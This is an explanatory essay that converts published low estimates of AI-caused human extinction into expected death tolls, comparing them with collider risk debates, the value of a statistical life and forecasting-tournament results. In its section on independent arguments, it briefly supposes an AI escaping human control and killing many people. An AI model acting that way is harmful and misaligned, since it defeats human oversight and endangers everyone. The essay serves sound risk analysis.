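# Expected deaths from AI at extinction estimates below one per cent, compared with risks society pays to reduce

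## What is an expected death toll, and why calculate one for an unlikely disaster?

An extinction estimate is a published probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by a stated date. Forecasters and AI researchers have made many such estimates. Some are below one per cent, and a few are below one in ten thousand. A disaster this unlikely may still deserve attention, since governments spend money every year on asteroid impacts, pandemics and nuclear accidents, some of which are also very unlikely. Comparing such different risks requires a measure that includes both the chance of a disaster and the number of people it would kill. The expected death toll is the simplest such measure.

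### Probability, expectation and the price of a small risk

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. An expected death toll is the expected value of a number of deaths. If an event would kill a known number of people, its expected death toll is that number multiplied by the probability that the event happens.

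Suppose a dam above a town has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bursting this year, and a burst would kill 5,000 people. The expected death toll for the year is 0.001 × 5,000, which is 5. This is an average rather than a prediction, since the year will end with either no deaths or 5,000, and the odds are 999 to 1 that it ends with none. A country with a thousand such dams, each failing independently, would lose about 5,000 people a year over the long run, or five per dam. In any one year it would have a 63 per cent chance of losing at least one dam. An inspector who considered only each dam's most likely toll, which is zero, would pass all thousand despite these expected deaths.

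Public agencies routinely reason this way. An agency that puts up a crash barrier does not know whose life the barrier will save, or whether it will save any. The agency knows roughly how much the barrier reduces the expected number of deaths, and it needs to put a monetary value on that reduction. Economists call the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death the value of a statistical life, and they infer it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department keeps up to date, sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The value for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it in line with prices and real incomes.

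The US Department of Transportation defines this sum by the extra cost that individuals would be willing to bear to reduce their risk of death. The name misleads many people into thinking it is what someone would accept in exchange for certain death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to escape a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that price, a repair that made the dam safe for a year would be worth up to $71 million, even though it would very probably save nobody.

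Extinction, unlike dam failure, can happen only once, so deaths could never average out to the expected toll over many cases. Anyone who multiplies a small chance of extinction by the world's population therefore needs to explain why the result matters.

### Kent's collider calculation

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, seems to have made the first careful attempt to give that reason, writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The collider smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2000, physicists discussed whether the collisions might create a "strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical substance called strange matter. For a disaster to follow, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to be possible, and the collider would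 have to be able to make one. The strangelet would then have to survive as it slowed down in ordinary matter, and fuse with one nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments that the earlier conditions would not be met convincing.

Two groups also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with the Moon and with one another for billions of years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon should be gone, or stars should be exploding more often than astronomers observe. Wit Busza and three colleagues argued from the Moon's survival in a report that Brookhaven's director had requested. Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, of the European laboratory CERN, argued from the rate of exploding stars. The CERN group concluded that the chance of the collider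 rapidly destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound safe and stringent.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the bound by the six billion people then alive and found that the CERN group's evidence allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound in the first version of the Brookhaven group's report was about 1 in 10,000, which allows 600,000 expected deaths. The report described this bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group refined the bound to 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000. It also removed the phrase and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable.

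Kent argues from four premises that an expected death toll matters even though by far the most likely result was that nobody would die.

1. How bad a risk is depends on the size of the possible harm as well as on its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million dollars is worse than the same chance of losing one dollar.
2. A community should treat a gamble as at least as bad as the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is ordinary risk aversion, and it explains why people sensibly buy insurance although insurers profit on average.
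3. Many deaths at once are at least as bad as the same number of deaths singly, so the cost per death never falls as the toll rises.
4. Officials would not have approved the collider if they had known that it would kill exactly 120 people.

Risk aversion means the gamble is at least 2/100,000,000 as bad as killing six billion people for certain. Six billion is 50 million times 120, and the harm per death never falls as the toll rises, so killing six billion people is at least 50 million times as bad as killing 120. Multiplying 50 million by 2/100,000,000 gives 1, so the gamble is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, which officials would have refused.

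The claim about officials is a safe guess about politics; Kent supposed that most people would set the limit below ten deaths. The argument depends more on the assumption about many deaths at once. Someone who counts every death equally and has no particular dislike of gambles still arrives at 120. To get a lower number, one would have to believe that each further death matters less once enough people have died, or that a society should prefer gambling with lives to losing a few for certain. Neither view has much appeal as a basis for public policy. Kent's total also excludes everyone not yet born, who would number ten million times the present population by a rough count in the same paper.

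Kent's case depends on adding up the risk to each of the six billion people for whom the laboratory was deciding. Each person's share was 2 in 100 million, which, as Kent concedes, is about the chance that a typical American dies in a shark attack in a given year. Few people worry about that risk, and someone deciding only for themselves could reasonably ignore it. Some philosophers doubt that chances this small should be included in such a sum at all.

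### A bound is not an estimate

The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit on the expected toll, not a forecast. The CERN group had shown that a risk above a certain level would conflict with astronomical observations, but not where below that level the true risk lies. Kent stresses that it may have been zero, and that if current physics is right it was exactly zero. In Kent's view, the sensible way to use a bound is to assume the highest risk it allows and ask whether one would still go ahead. If the answer is no, the bound is not reassuring on its own, although it might be when combined with a good theoretical argument.

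Bounds are easy to misread, even for the people who calculate them. The CERN group calculated that the risk of the collider destroying the Earth was at most 1 in 500 million for each year of running, and wrote that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. If the true risk equalled the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time would be about 63 per cent, the same as for the thousand dams.

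Kent contrasts these bounds with a figure from the Second World War. Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of it causing a global catastrophe, by igniting the atmosphere or the oceans, had been above three in a million. According to the published interview, calculation had put the chance slightly lower. Because this figure was an estimate rather than an upper bound, multiplying it by a population of six billion gives an expected toll of about 18,000 deaths, not a maximum. But Kent could find no calculation that could have produced such a number, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the same project, thought Compton had made it up on the spot. Extinction estimates for AI take the same form, and a toll calculated from any of them is only as reliable as the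 judgement behind the probability.

### The charge of absurdity

De Rújula, who led the CERN panel, told *New Scientist* in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population of the world. His quoted remark does not identify a false premise. A similar objection would be reasonable. If theory rules the disaster out, then the figure of 120 shows only how much one kind of evidence can rule out, and a newspaper reader could easily mistake it for a prediction. But that objection is about presentation, and Kent had already granted the point about bounds.

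Kent replied sharply, recommending the comment to anyone inclined to automatically trust the experts an institution chooses to defend its own experiments. The real answer is the comparison with 120 certain deaths. Both groups had first presented their bounds as enough reassurance on their own. Anyone who accepts that claim but would have refused a collider sure to kill 120 people has to explain why the gamble is better.

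Other critics objected that Kent had counted the experiment's possible harm and ignored its benefits. Kent partly agrees, since knowledge of basic physics has value and might some day lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and the public had been told that this risk was negligible. Another worry was that strict limits on tiny risks would halt much of human activity. Kent thought this premature, because further theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk before the full machine ran. Kent went on to use rules on radioactive waste to derive limits far stricter than one expected death. Kent was also unpersuaded by the "asteroid test", a proposal to accept any man-made extinction risk smaller than the risk from asteroids.

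### Johnson and the courts

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, applied the calculation to law and found it useful but fragile. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, to decide whether a precaution was reasonable. Under the formula, a precaution is due if it costs less than the probability of an accident times the loss. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) tried this kind of reasoning on colliders, starting from a calculation by Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar. Posner put the Brookhaven collider's benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction over ten years and a loss of $500 trillion, which gives an expected loss of $500 million. With that loss included, the collider's costs exceed its benefits by $100 million.

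Johnson changed two of the inputs to values that seemed equally defensible, and the collider showed a net benefit of $1.1 billion. The value of a life made the largest difference. Posner had used $50,000, arguing that people will pay disproportionately little to avoid very small risks, while studies of wages in dangerous jobs suggested about $5 million. Johnson objected that an improbable death is just as bad as any other. At $5 million a life, the same one-in-a-million risk costs $30 billion, more than any plausible benefit from the collider. The expected number of deaths is 6,000 in either case, but the net benefit is unstable because it depends on the dollar value given to each death and on a guess at the benefits.

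The probability may be even less certain. Johnson drew on work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, who pointed out that an expert's probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full risk is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, times the chance that it is sound, plus the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, times the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a fatal flaw, and the chance of disaster would then be 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, five times the CERN group's bound.

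Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, still multiplied probability by deaths to show why courts should pay attention. A one-in-10,000 risk of killing a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and the same risk to everyone alive amounts to more than 700,000. American regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, yet the government's own laboratory had described an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of its collider destroying the Earth as comfortable. Opponents of the collider sued in 1999 and 2000, but no court meaningfully reviewed whether the risk was acceptable.

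Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, is more doubtful about numbers. When the main danger is something nobody has thought of, it is impossible to calculate a rigorous probability, and Johnson would have judges examine the assessors' conflicts of interest, the pressures from their institutions, and how far their reassurances depend on untested assumptions.

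## Which published estimates of AI extinction are below one per cent, and how reliable are they?

The best-documented low estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had records of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or cut the world's population below 5,000. Its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives the superforecasters' median estimates as 0.0001 per cent by 2030, 0.03 per cent by 2050 and 0.38 per cent by 2100.

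### How the superforecasters reached 0.38 per cent

Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so for the later dates the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. The 20 per cent of superforecasters who did this best gave a median of 0.088 per cent by 2100, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Superforecasters beat the experts at this task only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together, so the lower median may reflect familiarity with the group rather than better judgement.

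In their written reasons, they mostly argued that very powerful AI was a long way off and that killing everyone is extremely hard. The median superforecaster gave a 13 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, with AGI defined as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world to a similar degree. One team pointed out that some two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. Those tribes alone have twice as many people as the question allowed to survive. An AI with other aims would have little reason to hunt them down.

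This second belief is a reason to expect survivors, but it doesn't imply that few people would die. A disaster that left 6,000 people alive would not have counted as extinction. The same superforecasters gave a median estimate of 2.13 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. That is more than five times their estimate for extinction.

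Individual answers also varied enormously around the median. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, and in the tournament's published data the highest answer for 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did little to narrow the gap between superforecasters and experts.

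Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. In the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member guessed that superforecasters, who are used to thinking in probabilities, would be less easily swayed. A critic agreed but noted that a far weaker effect could still change their answers a thousandfold. The institute had not run the comparison on the tournament's participants.

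### The sceptics of 2023

The institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it brought together eleven people who thought the risk small and eleven who thought it large in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through staff of Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and through effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk by 2100 had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent.

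The sceptics' figure covers both extinction and an "unrecoverable collapse" of civilisation, because the Forecasting Research Institute counts either as an existential catastrophe in its full report. A sceptic's estimate for extinction alone could therefore only be the same or lower. Even with the broader definition, the sceptics' figure is below the tournament's 0.38 per cent, which is unsurprising because the organisers picked these people for their scepticism.

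The sceptics were confident even though they expected AI to progress about as far by 2100 as the concerned group did. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group reasoned from what happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, while the sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes.

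Over a thousand years, the two groups nearly agreed. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. The 0.12 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the deadline. Many of the sceptics considered even that figure worryingly high.

### LeCun and the answers near zero

Individual researchers have given lower figures with much less to support them. The best known comes from Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, and dates from April 2024. It is usually quoted as "below 0.01 per cent", which gives only an upper limit and no end date, and it rests on a comparison with an asteroid strike. David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts most claims about extinction risk, put the chance of AI "doom" by 2070 at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million, when pressed for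 a number in 2021. The most sceptical tenth of the tournament's superforecasters gave even lower figures.

Others put the chance at zero or close to it. Grady Booch, an American software engineer, compared it to the chance of all the oxygen in a room moving into one corner and suffocating whoever was inside. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said zero. The software engineer known as 15, who founded the website 15.ai, was more specific in September 2026, putting the chance of extinction by 2100 below one per cent on the grounds that people will always find ways to intervene.

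| Who | Estimate | By | What counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001%; 0.03%; 0.38% | 2030; 2050; 2100 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Median after team discussion |
| Sceptics in the 2023 exercise | 0.12% | 2100 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Median of eleven people after eight weeks |
| Thorstad, 2021 | 0.00002% | 2070 | "Doom" from AI | Personal judgement |
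| LeCun, 2024 | Below 0.01% | No date | AI wiping out humanity | Comparison with an asteroid |
| Booch, 2023 | About 0 | No date | "Doom" from AI | Analogy |
| Andreessen, 2024 | 0 | No date | "Doom" from AI | Personal judgement |
| 15, 2026 | Below 1% | 2100 | Extinction | Expects people to intervene |

Many estimates are far higher. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3 per cent by 2100, and AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within a century. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that other leading researchers backed his warning.

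### The 2026 survey of catastrophe

Most of these low figures are several years old, and the newest large survey did not include a question about extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes that survey. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-related catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panellists answered for two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

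| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also quotes the experts' figures, 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050, without naming a scenario.

Extinction would nearly always be a catastrophe too, except in a decline too gradual to kill a tenth of humanity in any five years. A consistent forecaster therefore gives extinction a probability no higher than catastrophe. An expert who holds the median view of the slow future must put extinction by 2030 at 0.08 per cent or less. For 2100, the catastrophe estimates of 2 and 10 per cent don't show whether the corresponding extinction estimates would be above or below one per cent.

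The institute's summary of the survey omits the superforecasters' median estimates for catastrophe but includes those for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70 per cent chance and the median expert 62 per cent, so superforecasters do not always rate AI risks lower than experts do.

### What became of the tournament's shorter forecasts

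By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Several were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that participants had greatly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcome that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
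|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are linked, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have made all of them. The participants did not underestimate technology in general, as they were too optimistic about clean energy. Machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

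The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with their extinction estimates. These results therefore do not support preferring the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to the experts' 3 per cent on the grounds that superforecasters are better at predicting, or the view that the more worried participants have proved to be better forecasters.

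The errors about AI matter more directly, because the expectation of slow progress was one of the two main reasons for the low estimates. Among superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 0.225 per cent, rising to 1 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. They gave AGI by 2070 a 13 per cent chance. A rough calculation can treat these medians as one person's views. That person would put the risk without AGI by 2070 at about 0.11 per cent, since 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0.11 is roughly 0.225. If they raised the chance of AGI by 2070 to 90 per cent and left the other estimates unchanged, the total risk would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.91 per cent.

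Changing the expected date alone would therefore quadruple the estimate and still leave it just under one per cent. A group's medians do not combine as neatly as one person's beliefs. Someone who had misjudged how fast AI would improve might also reconsider the 1 per cent. But the argument that a few thousand people would survive in remote places has not failed any test so far, because none of the 38 questions addressed it.

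Superforecasters' expectations have since moved in this direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2047, assuming this happens by the end of the century. That milestone differs from the AGI milestone in the 2022 survey, so comparing the two dates does not measure the shift exactly. The institute has not published an update to the 0.38 per cent extinction estimate.

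### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that governments should not rely on any of these estimates, high or low. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to someone who doubted it. Insurers can count past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. The usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but there is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

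The remaining basis for an estimate is personal judgement, and the tournament's participants disagreed widely. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less, so superforecasters were not alone in giving low estimates. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found no quantitative models, only the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

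A good track record would not help either, they argue, because ordinary scoring can hardly detect errors about rare events. A forecaster who always gives the true probability would barely outscore a rival who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, even though the rival exaggerates every risk smaller than that, some of them ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events the rival scores about a hundredth of a point worse on average under logarithmic scoring, a common method, so the gap over all events is roughly one ten-thousandth of a point. Chance makes individual scores vary far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this one would take something like a hundred million forecasts.

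On this view, even the low estimates could be far too high without anyone being able to tell, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that they are. One reason is that people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers or take up forecasting. Another is that under logarithmic scoring, the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is unlimited, so it is safer for forecasters to guess high. There is some evidence of the first effect in the tournament, mainly among the experts, about 42 per cent of whom had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

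A forecaster is penalised for giving too low a probability only if the event happens. Someone who gave one in a million to events with a true chance of one in ten thousand would make about 10,000 such forecasts, on average, before one came true. Nobody's record is long enough to expose that error. AI forecasters have not solved this problem. They now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still have to find out how this skill declines on more unusual questions.

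Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore object to using extinction forecasts to justify restrictions such as a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. They do not object to the forecasts as research, or to companies using them. They recommend policies that would help across a range of possible levels of risk, including a negligible one.

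A reader who commented on the essay replied that the problem of uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, which requires some knowledge of the risk too. If policies should be sound when the danger is negligible, the reader asked, shouldn't they also be sound when it is high? The objection seems right. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the possibility of underestimates in a footnote, arguing that the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and so carry the burden of proof. They add that possible underestimation would need the same scrutiny if anyone argued for restrictive policies from low estimates.

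The argument from liberty is also weaker against spending than against bans. Governments often pay for research, defence and flood barriers on contested judgements, and a government that spends nothing on a risk has also made a judgement about it. Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard to avoid numbers themselves. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called a 15 per cent chance of AI doom techno-optimistic, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015 per cent.

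Another commenter raised a problem that particularly affects low estimates. Forecasters can estimate the risk of asteroid impacts without considering human action, but AI exists only because people build it, and making it do what its users want is an ordinary part of building it. There is therefore no natural figure for the risk if nobody tried to prevent it. An estimate like that of 15, who expects people to intervene, is low because it assumes precautions, so it is not evidence that those precautions are unnecessary.

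### The chance that the argument is wrong

Many low estimates are the conclusion of an argument, and arguments can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the correction for flawed arguments, familiar from the collider debate, as a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for its being unlikely is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

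The published estimate supplies only P(X given A).

An argument might put the chance of AI extinction at 0.01 per cent, the ceiling usually credited to LeCun. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the argument is unsound, and the right figure in that case is 3 per cent, the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.309 per cent. This is about thirty times the original figure, and 97 per cent of it comes from the possibility of error. The corrected risk stays below 0.02 per cent only if the chance of a flaw is less than about 1 in 300.

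As evidence of how often careful arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical papers, which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because his theory left out radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. An extinction estimate for AI contains little calculation that could go wrong, so almost all the doubt concerns its theory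 and model, which are harder to check than arithmetic.

Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in an extremely small estimate is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is larger. The same reasoning would pull an estimate of 99 per cent down. They also deny that their method would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, which might destroy the world for some unknown reason, because not dropping it might do so just as easily and the two possibilities cancel out.

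The formula does not apply equally to every low estimate. A careful forecaster who gives 0.38 per cent may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. The correction matters most for answers of zero or nearly zero, and for the superforecasters' one in a million by 2030, because even a small allowance for error would be larger than the estimate.

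Independent arguments can reduce the doubt but never eliminate it. Ord and colleagues give the example of a safety study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which made three arguments about any black holes the collider might produce. The first was that they would evaporate. The second was that if they did not evaporate, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth if they were dangerous. The third was that even if they could lose their charge, the survival of old, dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed.

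A similar case for a low AI estimate is that powerful AI may be far off, that people may keep control of it when it comes, and that if they lose control, it may have no reason to kill everyone. The first argument has weakened since 2022. The other two are less independent than the arguments about black holes, because an AI capable enough to escape human control would probably also find it easier to kill many people. The argument that people in remote places would survive might hold even then, but they would number only a few thousand out of eight billion.

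## How many deaths do these estimates imply without counting future generations?

Calculating expected deaths from these estimates requires a figure for the world's population. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of about 8.3 billion for 1 July 2026, while the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. This difference changes the expected deaths by about one per cent, which hardly matters when the probabilities differ by factors of thousands. With 8.3 billion people, each hundredth of a percentage point of extinction risk adds 830,000 expected deaths.

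| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Expected deaths | Years left | Annualised toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% by 2100 | 31.5 million | 74 | 426,000 |
| Sceptics in the 2023 exercise | 0.12% by 2100 | 10 million | 74 | 135,000 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.03% by 2050 | 2.5 million | 24 | 104,000 |
| LeCun | Below 0.01%, no date (2100 assumed) | Up to 830,000 | 74 | Up to 11,000 |
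| Tournament superforecasters | 0.0001% by 2030 | 8,300 | 4 | 2,100 |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% by 2070 | 1,660 | 44 | 38 |

LeCun's figure requires the most guesswork. Assuming an end date of 2050 instead of 2100 would raise its expected deaths per year to about 35,000. The sceptics' estimate implies at most 10 million expected deaths at today's population, because it also covers an unrecoverable collapse, which might not kill everyone.

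The annualised tolls are calculated by spreading each full probability over only the years still to come, although the superforecasters finished in October 2022. Dividing by the years that remained then would lower the toll from 426,000 a year to about 404,000, and from 2,100 to about 1,000 for the forecast to 2030.

About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, a figure the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses in a paper on when to build very powerful AI. The superforecasters' estimate for 2100 implies as many expected deaths each year as now occur in about two and a half days, and Thorstad's implies as many as occur in about 20 seconds.

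### When the deaths would come

Dividing a toll by 74 spreads the risk evenly over the years to 2100, but the superforecasters' medians put about 92 per cent of it after 2050. Subtracting each of their medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 from the next gives about 2,100 expected deaths a year until 2030, 124,000 a year from 2031 to 2050, and 581,000 a year from 2051 to 2100. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the AI experts' median for 2050 as 1.1 per cent, more than a third of their 3 per cent for 2100.

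Even if the total risk stays at 0.38 per cent, the annual figures depend heavily on when it falls. If the whole risk fell before the end of 2050, it would amount to 1.3 million expected deaths a year until then and none afterwards. The toll also depends on the end date. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 1 per cent by 2100 to 3 per cent by 2200, so a toll that stops at 2100 would leave out two-thirds of the risk they estimated by 2200.

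Extinction later in the century would also kill more people, because the population is expected to grow. The United Nations expects the world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Multiplying the superforecasters' risk for each period by that period's projected population gives about 38 million expected deaths, roughly a fifth more than the 31.5 million in the table.

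Many of those 38 million would be people who have not been born yet. An expected death toll counts them because they would live and then die in the disaster. It leaves out only the future lives that extinction would prevent from starting. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, distinguishes two views among people who give no weight to lives that never begin. Some care only about people who exist now, while others care about everyone who will be alive when disaster comes. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a timer set for a thousand years, which will certainly harm the people it kills, even though none of them is alive today.

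The expected toll is much lower if only people alive today are counted. The Pew Research Center, using UN projections, estimates that 2.4 billion people will be aged 65 or over in 2100. Everyone alive now who survives until then will be at least 73, so there will be fewer than 2.4 billion of them. If the number of today's people still living falls in a straight line from 8.3 billion now to 2.4 billion in 2100, the expected toll among them, using the superforecasters' timing, is about 17 million, a little over half the figure in the table.

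### Counting years of life

A death toll gives the same weight to the death of a child and that of a ninety-year-old. Health economists often count years of life lost instead, and Lewis did this for extinction. The world population was 7.6 billion, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. The average person therefore had 32.5 years left, and the sudden death of everyone would have meant the loss of 247 billion years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 40 years per person, the rounded difference between a life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30.

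Both subtractions somewhat understate the loss, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die young, and someone who has already reached 40 can expect to live past that average. If each person who died lost 40 years, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would imply an expected loss of 1.26 billion years of life, and their estimate of one in a million by 2030 would imply 332,000 years.

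Counting years of life lost makes extinction look worse relative to ordinary causes of death, because many of those kill mainly old people, while extinction would kill people of every age. The 31.5 million expected deaths would mean the loss of as many years of life as 63 million deaths among people who each had 20 years left. The comparison assumes that death is bad because of the life it takes away, and Lewis notes that some philosophers reject this.

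The years lost per death will probably shrink as the world ages. The Pew Research Center expects the median age to rise from 31 to 42 by 2100. If life expectancy stayed at 73, Bostrom's subtraction would give 31 years lost per person, though rising life expectancy would offset some of the decline. Lewis expected ageing to make a modest difference overall.

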